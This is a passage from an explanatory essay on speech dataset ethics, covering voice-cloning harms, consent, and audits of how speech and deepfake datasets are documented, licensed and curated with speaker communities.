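| Subject of the system | A company clones a voice actor from old recordings |
| Interacts with it | A grandparent gets a call from a fake grandchild who claims to have had an accident |
| Suffers from it | Police force their way into a home after a synthetic voice reports a bogus emergency |
| Excluded from it | No incidents found |

One person can belong in several rows, as when the grandparent sends money to the caller. The researchers suggest that speech generators may exclude people with speech impediments if developers ignore their needs. The last row probably has no incidents because journalists are less likely to report on a product that doesn't work for Ruth than on a scam.

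*V.O.I.C.E* (Sharma and Dudas, 2026), a larger and more recent study, supports the idea that risk depends on the person. It drew on 569 incidents, direct reports from people in the United States and 2,221 Reddit discussions. Its taxonomy relates risk to factors such as how exposed someone's voice is and what legal protection they have. Joining a public dataset could take Ruth's exposure from no speech online to two hours that strangers can download.

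One possible protection is the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name, voice and other recognisable features. In a summary of the study, Sony AI says its researchers were the first to identify violations of this right as a risk, and cites Scarlett Johansson's complaint about a synthetic voice. The claim to be first can only apply to lists of AI harms, because the legal right is decades older than the technology.

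The researchers distinguish these violations from "identity hijack", in which a company takes a voice for its qualities and doesn't care whose it is. In one case, a company wanted a female voice with a North American accent and used the actor Beverly Standing's. Hijacking is the more likely danger for Ruth, for example if a game studio wants a convincing slurred voice. The right of publicity might not help her much, depending on where she lives, because her identity adds little to the voice's commercial value.

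### Consent to voice cloning

A speaker who agrees to let developers train speech recognition on her recordings has not agreed to let anyone clone her voice. Speech recognition only produces text, but a voice-cloning system uses text and a sample of her speech to produce a recording in which she appears to say words she never said. Journalists have cloned their own voices to show how criminals could get past banks' voice checks.

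In five of the 35 incidents, companies used voice actors' voices to train and release speech generators, often under contracts that allowed unlimited use. Some of the actors had signed in 2005 or 2016, before the current technology existed, and others had not understood what they were agreeing to.

A flat ban on cloning would be wrong too, since Ruth might want to speak using a clearer synthetic version of her own voice. Asking about each use separately is better. Kyutai, a French AI lab, lists training speech generators and publishing the recordings as separate purposes in its *Privacy Policy* for a voice donation project, and relies on the donor's consent for each. Donors who withdraw their consent to training can have their data deleted. Separate permissions are harder to respect when one model both recognises and generates speech, as speech-to-speech models do.

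The Mozilla Foundation tightened access to Common Voice in October 2025. It now offers the dataset only through Mozilla Data Collective, where developers need an account and must accept new terms. Mozilla Data Collective's *Terms of Service* (2025) prohibit developers from violating anyone's rights of publicity or privacy. Developers must also keep personal data out of their models' outputs and tell downstream users that the outputs are machine-generated.

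Cloning a particular volunteer's voice would very likely break these rules, but training a general speech generator on everyone's recordings probably would not, even though Mozilla doesn't list speech generation as an intended use. Mozilla can close the account of a developer who breaks the terms. The developer must then delete any copies, but that duty is "subject to" the dataset's own licence, CC0, which doesn't require deletion. The new terms also don't bind people who downloaded earlier releases and never opened an account.

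## Whether speech datasets are documented this way

Papakyriakopoulos recommends in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summary that creators release a completed augmented datasheet with their speech dataset. Three and a half years after the paper came out, nobody appears to have done so, or at least not where others can easily find it.

### Completed datasheets

Searches for the augmented datasheet by name turn up papers that cite it, but no dataset whose creators filled it in. A small dataset may include a completed copy that the searches missed. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues put blank Word and LaTeX templates online, so a lack of templates doesn't explain the result. They also posted worked examples, but they wrote these themselves about other people's datasets.

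Sony AI's 2025 audit of dataset documentation, TEDI, doesn't cite the augmented datasheet, although Xiang worked on both. Other groups have also gone back to the original 2018 datasheet. Lelapa AI's *Datasheet* (2024), for a dataset of Afrikaans call-centre speech, names the original as its basis. In *Sound Check* (2025), Agnew, Barnett and colleagues found that audio datasets often have little documentation and wrote their own extension of the original for music, speech and other sounds. They call the results "augmented datasheets" too.

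Mozilla's datasheets look more like the Sony AI form. One from Mozilla Common Voice (2025) covers spontaneous speech in 21 languages, from Scots to Toba Qom. It lists speakers and hours for each language, separates recorded hours from validated ones (34 and 11 hours for Thur), and lists the transcript symbols for hesitations and unintelligible speech. But it doesn't mention the Sony AI questions or give a source for its format. Anyone documenting speech would report hours and speakers, so Mozilla may well have chosen these items independently.

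*Promoting the Responsible Development of Speech Datasets for Mental Health and Neurological Disorders Research* (Mancini, Tanevska and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to adapting the augmented datasheets. It contains a checklist for recordings of people with conditions such as depression, Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, and it cites the datasheet paper on diversity and on balancing privacy with openness. But it doesn't present the checklist as a version of the datasheet questions, and much of the checklist comes from research on ethics in mental health. The checklist includes medical items, such as which diagnostic criteria the dataset's creators used.

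They then applied the checklist to papers describing 36 datasets:

| Information in the paper | Datasets (of 36) |
|---|---|
| Approval by an ethics board | 21 |
| Informed consent | 20 |
| Recording equipment and settings | 12 |
| Privacy measures | 10 |
| Storage and security | 9 |
| Speakers' ethnicity | 2 |

Some of the other 16 teams probably got consent without recording it, since hospitals and universities usually require it for research with patients. Missing technical details can also cause problems. DAIC-WoZ, a popular dataset of interviews, labels each speaker as depressed or not based on a questionnaire score, but the paper that introduced it didn't give the cut-off. Most researchers have counted scores above 9 as depressed, but one team counted only scores above 10, so its results aren't directly comparable with the rest.

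### What TEDI measured

Hutiri and colleagues compiled 143 Trustworthy and Ethical Dataset Indicators (TEDI), mostly from existing documentation schemes and guidelines, and checked the list in informal interviews with people who had collected data. Each indicator is a question about whether a dataset's documents give a particular detail, such as whether speakers can withdraw consent after the collection ends. The ethical indicators are grouped under autonomy, benefit, justice and avoiding harm, and the others under reliability, transparency and accountability.

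The team searched Papers with Code for datasets that include human voices and had more than 10 citations on 30 August 2024, and found 77. They added datasets mentioned in the papers behind those 77, some recent ones that hadn't had time to collect citations, and some that they knew developers often used for speech generators. The final 114 include many video datasets in which people happen to talk or sing. Most are well known, and obscure datasets may have even thinner documentation.

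An annotator can answer each question with "not applicable", "no", "yes" or "yes with evidence or justification". If a paper states that taking part was voluntary, the answer for voluntary consent is "yes". If it also reproduces the message that speakers received, the answer is "yes with evidence". Neither answer establishes that the speakers were free to refuse, since they might have been students whose professor was running the project. Similarly, a "no" means only that the documents don't mention the practice.

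Hutiri and colleagues marked whole categories for each dataset rather than answering all 143 questions, and one "yes" was enough to mark a category. Consent has nine indicators, but a paper that says only that speakers agreed gets the same mark as one that also explains how to withdraw and how quickly the creators will respond. The team calls this the most optimistic view of the documents.

Even so, only a few datasets had documentation on consent, privacy or harmful content, such as abusive speech. Licensing and ownership was the only ethical category that more than half of the datasets covered, and naming a licence was enough to count. The results depended heavily on how the creators had obtained the main recordings or videos:

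| Source of the main material | Share of datasets | Ethical information in the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scraped from the internet | 30% | Almost nothing beyond a licence, including on consent, privacy and harmful content |
| Taken from an existing dataset | 25% | Consent and privacy conspicuously absent |
| Collected directly from people the team knew | 23% | More than for most methods; over half cover representation |
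| Crowdsourced from volunteers or paid workers | 11% | More than for most methods; over half cover pay and participants' control |
| Selected from a larger source | 8% | Almost nothing beyond a licence |
| Synthetic | 2% | Almost nothing beyond a licence |

(The table omits proprietary material, at 7%. Some datasets combine several methods.)

This pattern isn't surprising, because researchers who record speakers in person have to ask permission and can easily report that they did, whereas someone who downloads 10,000 hours of video hasn't asked any of the speakers.

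Scraping is also the most common method for datasets above 1,000 hours, but a few exceptions suggest that large datasets can be collected ethically. Golos, a Russian dataset, has 1,240 hours of speech, a tenth of it recorded directly and the rest crowdsourced. FLEURS has 1,400 hours of crowdsourced speech in many languages, and Common Voice has over 30,000 hours from volunteers. Common Voice is encouraging but not easy to copy, since no other dataset in the audit comes close to its size without scraping or reusing existing recordings.

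### Licences and sources

Licensing was the best-documented ethical category in TEDI, but a stated licence can be misleading. In *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024) traced 95 speech recognition datasets to their original sources, sometimes through a chain of websites, code repositories and papers. They found no documentation of a licence or intended use for 14% of the speech datasets, compared with 36% of the video datasets.

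The larger problem was that dataset licences often didn't match the terms of their sources. Dataset licences limited 26% of the speech hours to non-commercial use, but sources placed some non-commercial restriction on 78%. For 55% of the hours, a source had restrictions but the dataset's licence was permissive or missing. YouTube supplied 69% of the speech data, and its terms forbid outsiders from crawling the site. A few enormous datasets strongly affect figures measured in hours, and Longpre and colleagues treat whether such terms are enforceable as an open legal question. Still, a developer who trusts the licence on a dataset's page could easily be wrong about what the sources allow. A blank licence field would arguably do less damage, because it would at least prompt the developer to check.

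In a newer audit, *Ethical and Technical Limits of Deepfake Speech Datasets*, Staněk, Trnovská and colleagues (2026) reviewed 39 datasets for training software to detect fake voices. These datasets combine real and synthetic speech, so their creators need to document both. Eight had no licence, a somewhat higher share than in the speech recognition audit. Only 19 gave both the number of speakers and how many were male and female. Information on accent, age, ethnicity and disability was largely absent, so a bank couldn't use these datasets to check whether a detector mistakes callers with strong accents for machines.

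Many of the 39 also take their real speech from the same few sources, such as LibriVox audiobooks and VCTK, a collection of recordings of English speakers. Researchers often train a detector on one dataset and test it on another to see how well it works on unfamiliar voices. If both datasets contain the same recordings, the detector may recognise quirks of those recordings and score higher than it would on real calls. Staněk and colleagues couldn't measure the overlap precisely because many creators don't disclose which speakers they used.

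Reuse also passes gaps in documentation from one dataset to the next. If the creators of the first dataset never asked the speakers about their accents, the creators of later datasets built from it can't supply the answer. But reuse is a reason for some optimism too, because good datasheets for a few popular datasets would help many developers. Half of the speech recognition papers that Hutiri and colleagues counted on Papers with Code use LibriSpeech.

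### Why documentation lags

Reid and Williams (2023), in *Right the docs*, interviewed 13 people who work with voice data and examined the documentation of nine datasets. They did the interviews before the augmented datasheet was available, so the study describes the situation that Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues were trying to change. All nine datasets had a summary and listed total hours, and eight had information on gender. Only two covered accent, one covered age or nationality, and one explicitly described the recording environment.

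Reid and Williams call the people who make a dataset "chefs". The trial on five datasets suggested that often only the chefs can supply the missing details, and they may forget them within months. Documentation takes up their time but mostly benefits strangers, especially "scavengers", developers who depend on free data because they can't afford commercial data. Scavengers can't easily pay chefs for better datasheets or even complain about bad ones. This mismatch between who does the work and who benefits seems a more likely explanation for the missing datasheets than the wording of the questions, although the form's 87 entries probably also discourage people from completing it.

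Chefs also had no common format to follow. One said that everybody had their own file structure for similar information. Another had copied the structure of a well-known dataset without much thought. Copying is a sensible way to save time, but it also reproduces any gaps in the original.

Even when a dataset is documented, developers may not read the documentation. One developer had worked with a very popular dataset for some time before listening to it closely and realising that all the voices were North American. The creators had stated this explicitly in the accompanying paper, but the developer hadn't consulted it. Listening to the recordings instead is practical only for small datasets. One team needed several people to play and transcribe 12,000 recordings, which came to just 20 hours of audio.

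Reid and Williams welcome the augmented datasheet as a common format but don't think it is enough alone. They also want standard categories for things such as accent and recording environment, tools that estimate missing details for old datasets, and pressure from journals and hosting sites. Hugging Face, for example, showed datasheets but didn't require anyone to complete them, and many were blank. Common Voice's page there left out the dataset's limitations.

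Requiring documentation at publication looks the most promising of these ideas, because it gives dataset creators a reason to record details while they still remember them. Some would fill in the form carelessly, but reviewers could at least challenge their answers. Tools that estimate a speaker's age or accent are riskier. They will make mistakes, probably more often for the speakers developers know least about, and Reid and Williams note that police could misuse the same technology.

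None of this would help with data that companies keep private. In the papers that Agnew and colleagues reviewed, researchers used 77 proprietary audio datasets and did not release 61 of them, often without giving a reason.

### Letting speakers decide

A more serious criticism is that speakers would have no say in the datasheets even if every dataset creator completed one. Researchers choose the questions and write the answers, so a team could accurately report every consent form and dialect for a dataset that its speakers would never have wanted.

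*Towards participatory speech dataset curation* (Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to give speakers more control. It cites the datasheet paper once, for the point that accurate annotation takes a lot of work from people in the language community. Its example, speech from LGBTQIA+ people, shows what researchers working alone might miss. Many datasets routinely label gender, but for a non-binary speaker that label reveals membership of a group with good reason to be wary, given past attempts to build software that guesses people's sexuality.

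Their framework has four phases, and a group can return to an earlier one when its plans change:

- Community: members decide whom the project serves and state whom it leaves out.
- Project formulation: they choose the kind of speech, the permitted uses, where to store the data and whether to publish it.
- Modes of participation: people can record, annotate or organise, and they settle how to credit the work, for instance with pay or authorship.
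- Personal autonomy: the group works out which decisions need general agreement and which belong to each speaker.

The last phase is probably the hardest. If half the group wants to publish and the other half is afraid to, each person could decide about their own recordings, but the published ones might still help someone build software that targets the people who withheld theirs. Sheppard and colleagues recognise that one person's choice can affect the others, and they offer no rule for settling such conflicts. They also haven't yet used the framework to make a dataset.

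StammerTalk, an earlier project, produced a speech dataset. Speech researchers who stutter started the project and invited anyone in an online stuttering community who identified as a stutterer to take part. The speakers recorded conversations about their lives and commands for voice assistants, all in Chinese. Community members then argued for making the dataset public. In a later survey, both researchers and speakers described the work as empowering.

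Mancini and colleagues give the usual advice on sensitive recordings, which is to keep them strictly secure and take care not to identify participants as members of a vulnerable group. A team following that advice might have restricted access to these recordings against the speakers' wishes. The case doesn't show that people who stutter generally want publicity, since those who do are more likely to volunteer. StammerTalk's core team also designed the project without the other speakers, so even this example doesn't follow the full framework.

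Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues largely agree. They urge dataset creators to work with affected communities, and they offer the questions as an aid to ethical decisions that people still have to make. That is a fair answer to the charge that they meant paperwork to replace working with speakers, but it is less convincing as a defence of the form in practice, because a busy team can complete it without involving the community.

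TEDI goes further, with nine indicators on control that include whether speakers can influence which recordings the team collects and which labels it uses. However, a dataset could get a "yes" for control just because its creators had tested their answer options in a pilot, so the result for crowdsourced datasets is weak evidence of how often speakers decided anything. A more useful datasheet entry would state who decided to release the recordings and whether the speakers could have stopped the release.
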